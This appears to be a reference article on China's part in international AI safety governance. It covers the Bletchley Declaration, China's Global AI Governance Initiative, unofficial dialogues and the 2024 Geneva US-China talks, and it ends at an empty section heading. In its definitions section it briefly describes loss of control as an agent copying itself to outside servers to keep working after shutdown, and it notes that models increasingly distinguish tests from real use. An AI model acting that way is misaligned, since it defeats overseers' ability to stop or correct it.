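# China and international AI safety governance since the Bletchley Declaration

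## What counts as agreement on AI risk, and who speaks for China

International AI safety governance is the loose set of declarations, summits, government talks and expert meetings through which states try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. China joined the Western-led part of it in November 2023, when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. Since then it has issued a joint declaration on AI with France and held government talks on AI with the United States in 2024 and 2026. Chinese scholars and former officials have also met Western counterparts in a series of unofficial dialogues.

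Chinese and Western officials now often describe the dangers of AI in similar words, but that does not necessarily mean they agree. Two governments can accept the same sentence and interpret it differently, and a delegate who welcomes a safety measure abroad may have no power over the companies that would have to carry it out at home.

### The systems and the risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with narrow systems whose abilities are comparably dangerous. A general-purpose model can write prose, program and answer chemistry questions, while a narrow system does a single job, such as designing proteins. This definition follows *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which defines the frontier relative to "today's most advanced models". Because the frontier moves as models improve,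 a promise about frontier AI also covers systems built after governments made it.

The Bletchley signatories singled out two sources of danger, intentional misuse and unintended "issues of control". Governments at the summit also commissioned a recurring scientific assessment, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and treats loss of control as one kind of malfunction. But ordinary accidents and loss of control call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of risk: misuse, accidents and loss of control.

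Misuse, the simplest kind of AI risk, occurs when a person uses a working system to do harm, for instance to find weaknesses in a bank's software and break in. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of such attacks on American banks at scale. It argued for US-China talks on the grounds that a model built in either country can do catastrophic harm anywhere.

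In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) might put faulty code into a hospital's booking system and wipe the records. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has described how an accident could grow into a crisis between states if one side mistook a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate attack. Her argument appears in a May 2026 newsletter survey of Chinese opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

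Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One example would be an agent that copies itself to outside servers and keeps working there after its developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system must be outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon would meet only the first definition. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control in the stricter sense, but noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

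In November 2025, at the thirteenth round of an unofficial China–US dialogue, experts from the two countries were still working on their understanding of "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua, where Xiao is deputy director. So when the term appears in both Chinese and Western texts, it shows a shared worry but doesn't establish how bad things must get before either side would call them a loss of control.

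### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 1.5 talks include officials, usually in a private capacity, and outside experts. Track 2 talks bring together scholars, former officials, scientists or company staff, but no serving officials.

The unofficial tracks exist because officials on duty can say so little. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace, in an explainer from USIP, points out that Track 1.5 lets them go beyond their talking points and float a policy idea before their government has to own it. It also gives them somewhere to meet when official talks have broken down. China and the United States have used the format for nuclear weapons. From 2004 to 2019 serving officials and military officers from the two countries met retired officials and think-tank experts in a Strategic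 Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, an example that comes from NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that runs dialogues of this sort itself.)

Ideas from these meetings reach governments only if someone passes them on. Participants do this by briefing officials in confidence, writing memos or publishing articles. Track 2 talks sometimes lead to major official agreements, as with the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began in Track 2 and finished in Track 1. But until an official takes up a Track 2 text, it commits only the people who signed it.

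The labels fit China less neatly than they fit the United States. Many of the Chinese scholars in Track 2 work for institutes with ties to the state, and some may arrive with something close to instructions. Those ties probably make them better messengers to Beijing than an American professor is to Washington. They also make the scholars' silences harder to interpret, because an outsider cannot tell whether a silence reflects their own doubts or the government's.

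### Declarations, joint statements and readouts

Declarations and joint statements are texts that all sides have agreed to publish. Governments tend to use "declaration" for a list of principles, often from a large summit, and "joint statement" for what two or three of them issue after a meeting, but the title doesn't affect legal force. A readout, by contrast, is one government's own summary of a meeting, and the other side need not agree with it.

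Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports two differing accounts of the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told an American television channel that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The accounts do not conflict, but Bessent described an agreement between the presidents about military operations, while Xinhua described a proposal by Xi about AI in general. Without a joint text, each government is responsible only for its own account.

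American and Chinese accounts can differ even on what to call the technology. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "AI".

None of the declarations or statements on AI that China has accepted with Western governments since 2023 is legally binding, and their drafters choose verbs to reflect that. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in such texts and to prefer "should" or "intend to", though it notes that other countries may follow different practices. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists, is drafting its own guidance. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding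 International Agreements*, presented the Commission's first five draft conclusions as chair of the drafting committee. Under this draft, whether a text is binding depends on whether the participants meant to be bound, and neither its title nor any single phrase is decisive.

Non-binding texts can still matter a good deal. The US State Department credits them with moral and political weight, and members of the UN commission noted that they may influence how lawyers later interpret a treaty. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress the non-binding texts likely to matter most for foreign policy, according to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*. Their main use is probably political, because a signature gives officials a reason to keep meeting and critics a standard to hold a government to. The Helsinki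 Final Act of 1975 was not legally binding, but within a year Soviet dissidents had founded a group in Moscow to record their government's violations of it.

### Four levels of convergence

Convergence here means agreement at one of four levels: naming the same risk, accepting the same text, adopting the same safety measure, or taking a step that the other side can check. The scale is this reference's own, and no government or treaty uses it. Arms control has an example of each level.

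At level one, both sides name the same risk, each in its own words. In 1965, the United States and the Soviet Union both warned against the spread of nuclear weapons but proposed separate draft treaties. According to NTI, their officials got closer to a common text in 1967, during a hike near Lake Geneva.

At level two, states agree to the same text, which can stay at that level for years. In 2019 a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, adopted 11 guiding principles. China and the United States both supported this work. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, argues in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that neither these principles nor the AI summits had brought states meaningfully closer to binding rules.

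Level three requires both sides to put the same safety measure into practice. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching Soviet cuts. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, so each side largely had to trust that the other was making its cuts. The AI equivalent would be two governments requiring developers to run the same dangerous-capability test before releasing a model.

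At level four, one side takes a step that the other can check. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to admit foreign inspectors on request. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year. For AI, one country might let the other's experts repeat a safety test and compare the results.

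The Stockholm Document was a political commitment with no legal force, which is why it is a better model for AI than the famous missile treaties. Compliance can be verified without legal force, so a non-binding AI text could in principle reach level four. States can also skip levels, as Bush and Gorbachev did when they reached the third without the second. A higher level does not make an agreement more important, since two governments could verify something trivial and leave the dangerous activity unaddressed.

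### The Chinese bodies

Five kinds of Chinese institution appear in the record, and each controls something different.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs manages diplomatic relations and the wording of China's international positions, but it does not supervise AI companies. After Trump's visit in May 2026, it announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology steers national research policy and research ethics, and one of its vice-ministers represented China at Bletchley.

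The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including the generative AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. Before launching such a service, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Of the bodies named here, it has the most direct control over what a Chinese developer may release. An international commitment on model testing would have the most effect if the Cyberspace Administration wrote it into those assessments.

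The Ministry of Commerce handles trade negotiations and China's own export restrictions, including controls on rare earths, which are metals needed for magnets and electronics. China had suspended those controls until November 2026 as part of a wider truce with Washington, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

State-linked institutes differ in how close they are to government. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences answers to the central government, and outside researchers generally connect the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) with the Ministry of State Security. University centres such as CISS at Tsinghua and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai are further from government. None of them can commit the state, but their publications show which ideas are considered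 respectable in Beijing and Shanghai. In the May 2026 newsletter survey, a CICIR essay treats loss of control as a possible trigger for nuclear, biological and financial trouble, while Cai Cuihong of Fudan welcomes exchanges on safety incidents and testing methods but rejects compliance rules that Washington defines alone. According to the newsletter, such views help to shape the domestic debate but are not government policy.

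The rank of the officials who attend a meeting is one limit on what it can achieve. A Chinese vice-premier outranks the ministers and can get several ministries to act on a promise, which a mid-level diplomat cannot do. Mid-level officials held the first US–China government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and RSIS recorded that neither side expected tangible results. In September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team in New York opposite Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

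A meeting's subject matters as much as the rank of the people attending, and the New York meeting was a trade negotiation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short Xinhua report, mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman who afterwards called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. It was the first only within that mechanism, because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. The trade channel brings senior officials and regular meetings, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs, so either side can withhold cooperation on one to gain concessions on the other. The negotiators who run the channel are also not the officials who assess AI models.

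US export controls are the item on that table closest to AI. They bar companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, without a licence. They come up in every conversation about AI safety with China because computing power largely determines who can build frontier AI. The government warning Beijing about dangerous models is also trying to keep it from building the best ones, and Beijing's readout from Geneva objected to American "restrictions and pressure". In November 2026, the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Washington tightened the rules again that month, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

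## November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the British summit, at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the initiative to the Secretary-General (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The English text contains eleven recommendations (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Some span several subjects, so the labels in this table are approximate.

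| What China recommends | Main concern |
|---|---|
| People-centred AI that also helps with problems such as climate change | Development |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying them with AI, and no use of AI to interfere in their affairs | Sovereignty |
| Joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and caution in military uses | Safety |
| Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, open-source release, and no exclusive groups or supply barriers | Equal access |
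| Testing based on levels of risk, and AI that always stays under human control | Safety |
| Laws to protect privacy and personal data | Individual rights |
| No discrimination in data or algorithms | Individual rights |
| Ethics reviews and clear lines of responsibility | Safety |
| Gradual rule-making by consensus, with respect for national differences | Sovereignty |
| New technology for preventing AI risks | Safety |
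| A stronger voice and more help for developing countries, and UN discussions on an international AI institution | Development and equal access |

Two of the safety points apply directly to frontier AI. China asked countries to fight AI misuse together and developers to keep AI under human control. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned of misuse and loss of control in a speech eight days after Xi's announcement. The two governments had therefore reached level one, naming the same risks, before the summit began. But the Initiative does not treat the most capable models as a separate category or mention catastrophic harm.

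The recommendation on equal access is largely a complaint about American export controls. In it, China objects to "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and trade restrictions. Washington had tightened its rules on advanced chips on 17 October, the day before Xi's announcement (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The original rules dated from 2022, so the Chinese drafters would have had reason to object even without the new ones.

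Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called the Initiative China's most comprehensive document so far on international AI governance. Concordia took the passage on terrorism as a hint that China might want to share information about such threats. It could tell that Beijing wanted the UN to host the discussion of an international institution, but not what kind of institution Beijing had in mind.

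### The dispute over the invitation

Sunak invited China against the wishes of part of his Conservative Party. The government confirmed the invitation in September, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The man denied the allegation. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly replied that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported in *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*.

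Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the AI summit. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). She also reminded him that in 2020 the government had ordered the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quoted her as saying that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that critics had likened the government's position to appeasement.

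In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The same day, his deputy, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted its invitation to the summit. According to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), ministers were still waiting to see whether Chinese officials would attend.

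Cleverly and Sunak argued that because China builds advanced AI, a safety effort without China would leave out much of the danger. Neither claimed that China was trustworthy. Their argument is a reasonable answer to the demand for a summit of allies only, but it does not address Truss's doubt about whether China would keep its word. How much that doubt mattered depended on what China was asked to promise at the summit.

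### The text of the declaration

Delegations had settled the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened on 1 November, according to the China Daily report *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023). The drafts are not public, so outsiders can only guess which phrases China asked for.

The first paragraphs of the declaration, as published by the UK Government, cover the benefits of AI and everyday concerns such as privacy, bias and transparency. The signatories welcome efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms". China's Initiative refers instead to "the rights and interests of humanity" and does not contain the phrase "human rights".

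In the passage on frontier AI, the signatories see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. They are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. One reason they give is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. The passage is much more alarming than anything in the Initiative.

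The wording on control is milder. The signatories refer to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a system to do what people want. The phrase covers both a chatbot that misunderstands an instruction and an agent that resists being shut down. The declaration does not use the phrase "loss of control". The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists it among the dangers that participants considered particularly pressing, but Britain issued that summary in its own name as chair, so China's signature does not cover it.

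The signatories promise to do four things:

- identify the safety risks that concern them all, and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks;
- develop risk-based policies in their own countries, and collaborate on them "as appropriate";
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep up a global dialogue on AI, and meet again in 2024.

Each promise gives governments wide discretion. The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" appear five times in the declaration, and the signatories twice mention "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could meet the second promise with the rules it was already writing for chatbots, and the United States could meet it with voluntary pledges from its companies.

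The signatories say that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. But they only "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous abilities, so neither a company that refuses nor its government would be breaking a commitment.

The declaration also lacks most of what would make it enforceable. It sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a measured ability to help someone build a weapon, above which a model needs special treatment. Signatories do not have to test models or make companies test them. They do not have to report on their progress, and nobody is responsible for checking it. The text does not cover military AI, open-source release or export controls.

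The declaration also omits several of China's main demands. It does not affirm an equal right to develop AI, condemn exclusive groups and supply barriers, or call for a UN institution. China did get some language close to its own. The signatories want to bridge the "digital divide" between rich and poor countries and help developing countries build AI capacity, and the references to national circumstances suit a government that dislikes foreign advice on its laws. Other developing countries at the summit, such as India and Kenya, also had reason to want much of this, so it may not have been a concession to China.

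### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke for China at the opening session, where he shared the stage with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Wu called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and said that people should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a Reuters report republished by RTHK. In another Reuters report, Coulter and Sandle quoted him as saying that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale", and that AI technologies should be publicly available on open-source terms.

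All of this comes from the Initiative, much of it almost word for word. Wu responded most directly to the summit by offering to increase "dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides and to contribute to an international framework for governing AI.

Wu and the declaration both address safety but differ in emphasis. On two points the vice-minister was firmer than the text his government signed. He wanted countries to set up a testing system, whereas the signatories only list "tools for safety testing" among what their policies should include, and his phrase about human control is stronger than "issues of control". But he gave no details of how either would work. Much of what Reuters quoted from him concerns equal rights and open access, which the declaration leaves out, and none of it mentions catastrophic harm. However, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray,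 2023) reports that he called for cooperation against the unintended harms of frontier models.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that he heard two disagreements with the United States in the speech. The first was Wu's defense of open release, a practice that benefits China and that some people in the West had begun to reject for fear that it would let anyone misuse the most powerful models. The second was Wu's insistence on every nation's right to develop AI, which Drexel took as an allusion to the chip restrictions.

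Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave the declaration little attention. Its report *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, published on the day of the signing, describes Wu's appearance, the delegation's promotion of the Initiative and its plans for bilateral talks, but does not mention the declaration. Gale and Xing did report the signing in China Daily, attributing the news to the British science ministry. Both reports are in English, so they are better evidence of how Beijing wanted to appear abroad than of what readers in China learned.

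### What China joined on the second day

On 2 November Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives" of governments. China appeared to be absent. Reuters reported that day that Chinese representatives had not taken part in the second day of talks, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph.

According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023), China's science ministry told reporters the next day that Wu had attended. A British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries' participation. Hall and Ray, whose article the University of Southampton republished, also place him at closed meetings of government leaders that day and say nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. But they wrote the following week and may have relied on the ministry's statement.

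So Wu very probably attended at least one closed meeting on the second day, but it is unclear which. He may have joined the digital ministers, who committed to a joint scientific report according to Britain's summary of the summit, because a vice-minister of science would have fitted in better with them than with prime ministers. This is a guess, and Reuters describes the meeting he attended only as a top-level ministerial one.

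Britain had several possible reasons to keep quiet about Wu. Dowden had said on television the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Wu was also junior to the others present, who included the American vice-president. And after weeks of criticism from his own party, Sunak had little to gain from a photograph with a Chinese official.

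At Bletchley, China was among the countries that agreed to support Bengio's scientific assessment. According to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), an advisory panel with members from the participating countries would guide the authors, who would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that every country had committed to nominate experts. This was China's most specific commitment at the summit, and outsiders could easily check whether China kept it.

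China did not join the agreement on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No Chinese company is on the list, although Alibaba and Tencent had sent people to the summit. The participants agreed that models should be tested before and after release and that the tests should cover dangers to national security and public safety. Governments would invest in their own ability to test, work towards common methods and, when it was safe, share results with other countries where companies would release the model.

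Even this agreement was fairly loose. Its participants "plan" to do most of these things, and the governments say they will act according to their circumstances. Sunak still called it a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. It was the only document from the summit that came close to a shared safety measure.

Nobody has publicly explained why China did not join. The Chinese ministry declined to give Reuters a reason and referred questions about the meeting to the British. China may not have been asked to join. The agreement refers to governments "with aligned interests", and Dowden's remark suggests that the hosts wanted a smaller group from the start. China's absence is also less striking because 18 of the 28 countries behind the declaration, including India, Switzerland and the Netherlands, are not on the list either. Its absence does not show that China refused to have its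 models tested, but it did leave China outside the testing system that other governments were starting to build the day after Wu called for one.

Participants also discussed stricter ideas and put them off to later summits. These included requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, turning voluntary commitments into law, and letting governments test models early in training. Britain's summary does not record which countries supported these ideas, so it gives no evidence of China's position.

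### What the signature cost China

By signing the declaration, China and its Western counterparts reached level two, the acceptance of a common text. They did not reach level three, because no signatory had to adopt any particular safety measure, and the testing agreement that might have led there did not include China. The declaration also created nothing that either side could check in the other's AI industry.

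Still, China arguably gave something up. It accepted the word "catastrophic" and a definition of frontier AI that set the most powerful models apart for special concern, neither of which it had put in its own Initiative two weeks earlier. The declaration left out most of the political language China had just asked the world to adopt, and a Western government ran the summit, though China would have preferred the UN. Sunak told the summit that some had said Britain should not invite China and others that it could never get an agreement, and that "both were wrong".

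The signature may also have helped people in China who wanted the government to take these risks seriously, because they could now point out that it had signed a text about them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, after Bletchley and the founding of the first AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, a group of internationally connected Chinese policy figures developed a body that could take part in talks on frontier risks. The declaration may not have been what prompted them, since the new institutes abroad also gave them a model to copy.

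One argument that China gave up nothing by signing is that the declaration's text asked for little. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the outcome as a collection of "commonplace platitudes". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit takeaways* (2023) considered the American and Chinese signatures a notable achievement but found little definite action. Hall and Ray suspect that governments can agree more easily on vague, long-term dangers than on present ones such as election disinformation, where a joint position would require them to change how they behave now.

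China also had less to lose than the United States from a text about frontier developers. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's rival chatbot even in Chinese. Any duties arising from the declaration would therefore have fallen first on American companies. Drexel thought that joining safety discussions could give China time to develop its own AI. He also thought that if China's leaders came to believe export controls would prevent them from keeping up, they might push for stricter international rules to slow the Americans down.

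The declaration also did not require China to change its domestic rules. Concordia noted that China's existing algorithm registrations and security reviews did not focus on frontier risks. A draft standard from October 2023 called for chatbot companies to test their models with 1,000 questions, and dealt mainly with matters such as forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy.

The sceptics are right that the declaration obliged China to do little. China promised to cooperate and to attend further meetings, and it could do both without restricting any Chinese model. Truss's warning that Beijing would not keep its promises was hard to test because the promises were so easy to keep. The sceptics are less convincing on the wording, since China agreed to a text that left out demands it had been pressing in public all month. It apparently thought a place in the discussion was worth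 that concession. The modest size of the concession and the choice of a vice-minister to make it both fit that explanation.

Drexel expected little to follow. He said American diplomats had often tried to separate shared problems such as climate change from the wider rivalry, but China had subordinated those problems to it. He added that Washington was itself waging something close to economic war on China over AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, because the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons even when their relations were bad. Those two governments had negotiated directly, which China and the United States had not yet done on AI.

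## The first US-China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2024

On 15 November 2023, thirteen days after the Bletchley summit closed, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. American officials later called this agreement "Woodside", while Chinese officials called it "San Francisco".

The two governments described the AI talks differently from the start. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and make the technology safer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) does not mention any risk from AI. The ministry listed the talks under "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on drugs,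 and put AI alongside climate change as a field of common interest. It also reported that Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China, and that he called on Washington to lift the sanctions. Beijing had therefore announced talks on AI in general, a subject broad enough to include chips.

The first meeting took six months to set up. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold it when they met in Beijing in April 2024, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May.

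### What each side wanted in Geneva

On a press call a few days beforehand, an American official said the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The United States also wanted to make "miscalculation and unintended conflict" less likely, according to an official quoted in NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024). The Americans also planned to complain that China's civilian, military and security uses of AI were harming the United States and its allies.

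*US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters preview by Martina and Hunnicutt, quoted a US official who ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". That took the chip controls off the agenda before the talks began. Reuters had also reported that Washington was planning further restrictions to keep US companies' most advanced AI models away from China and Russia.

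Beijing's aims are harder to document. Xi had asked at Woodside for cooperation on AI and an end to sanctions, and his delegates seem to have pursued both. They proposed joint research projects and tried to reverse the limits on technology transfers, according to *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), an analysis on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation. The Americans had publicly refused both before the talks. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that he thought China also joined international discussions of AI to gain insight and influence, and to present itself as a responsible power.

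### The delegations

Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council (NSC) and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security, and Center was acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

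Yang's department manages relations with the United States, while the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took the choice of Yang as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting as primarily about its relationship with Washington and secondarily about AI safety. According to the newsletter, the Americans had sent technology officials because they wanted a professional exchange about risk. Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate in August 2024, also thought the American team reflected an interest in concrete risks that the government could manage directly.

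According to matching lists that the two governments published after the meeting, China sent officials from the foreign ministry, the state planner (the National Development and Reform Commission), the science ministry, the industry ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, which decides which chatbots may launch in China. Press previews had mentioned only the foreign ministry and the state planner, which made it look as if China would send nobody with technical knowledge. The United States sent officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The new US AI Safety Institute was part of Commerce, but the lists do not show whether it sent anyone.

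Neither government named its delegates below the heads of delegation, and even an official from a technical ministry may never have tested a model. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis from the Asia Society, an American institute, describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva. If that is right, the delegates could describe their policies to each other but could hardly have compared test results or agreed on what level of capability should worry both sides.

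The military's absence is better documented, because no defence ministry appears on either list. The officials did not run either country's armed forces, so they could raise AI in nuclear command but had no authority to promise anything about it. Such a commitment would have had to come from higher up, as it did in Lima six months later.

### The two readouts

On 15 May, each government published its own account of the talks. The White House released *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The North American department of China's foreign ministry posted its account on its WeChat blog, and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives an official English version.

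| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Specific risks | Misuse only | None |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy, with benefits for rich and poor countries | Beneficial, safe and fair, with people first |
| Role of the United Nations | No mention; hopes for "global consensus" | "Main channel" for governing AI |
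| Misuse of AI by China | US raised concerns | No mention |
| American restrictions | No mention | China protested |
| Shared conclusion | None | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The two governments' readouts overlap little. Both governments called the meeting constructive, wanted AI to be safe and beneficial, and favoured some kind of broad international consensus. Neither mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although both had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, which singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Judging by the readouts, the Geneva talks did not even reach level one, where both sides name the same risk, though the delegates may well have discussed particular dangers in private.

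Only the Chinese account contains a conclusion that both sides supposedly shared, and it is a truism. The White House wrote that the two countries "exchanged perspectives" and then described only the American position.

The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese phrase on the United Nations as support for the UN "playing a leading role", but the official English term, "main channel", is slightly more flexible because it leaves room for other channels. The White House did not respond to the idea. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans also seemed reluctant to speak of global "rules" or "standards".

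The two complaints are the sharpest passages, and each government reported only its own. Washington did not specify what misuse it meant. Geopolitechs guessed at surveillance, disinformation and human rights, while the officials on the press call had put more weight on threats to American security. The Chinese protest is also vague, though observers generally took it to be about chips. English versions translate the same Chinese phrase as "restrictions and pressure", "restrictions and repression" or "restrictions and suppression", so the differences in severity come from the translators.

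### Why there was no joint statement

The simplest reason is that Washington had not sought one. Its officials had announced that they wanted an exchange of views, so the Associated Press' *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) described the meeting as an opening one.

A substantive statement would also have been difficult to write. China wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and an end to the chip restrictions. The Americans preferred to work through groups such as the G7, to which China does not belong, and had refused to negotiate on chips. If the statement had left these subjects out, China would have given up the points it cared about most, while the Americans would have had to drop their complaint about misuse or persuade China to endorse it.

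Regulation was also a source of distrust. Geopolitechs, whose author had taken part in several expert discussions on AI governance, reported that Americans doubted whether China took catastrophic risks seriously and would hold its companies to the same standards. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI. Some believed China was already ahead on regulation, since its companies had to watermark AI output, prove that their training data was lawful and pass safety evaluations. American companies had made voluntary promises, and an executive order on AI might not outlast the coming election.

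None of this would have prevented the two sides from jointly publishing the one sentence about opportunities and risks that China attributed to both of them. They may have thought it had too little content to be worth publishing. The United States was also in an election year, when a joint text with Beijing would do some political harm, and this one had almost no benefit.

### The second round that did not happen

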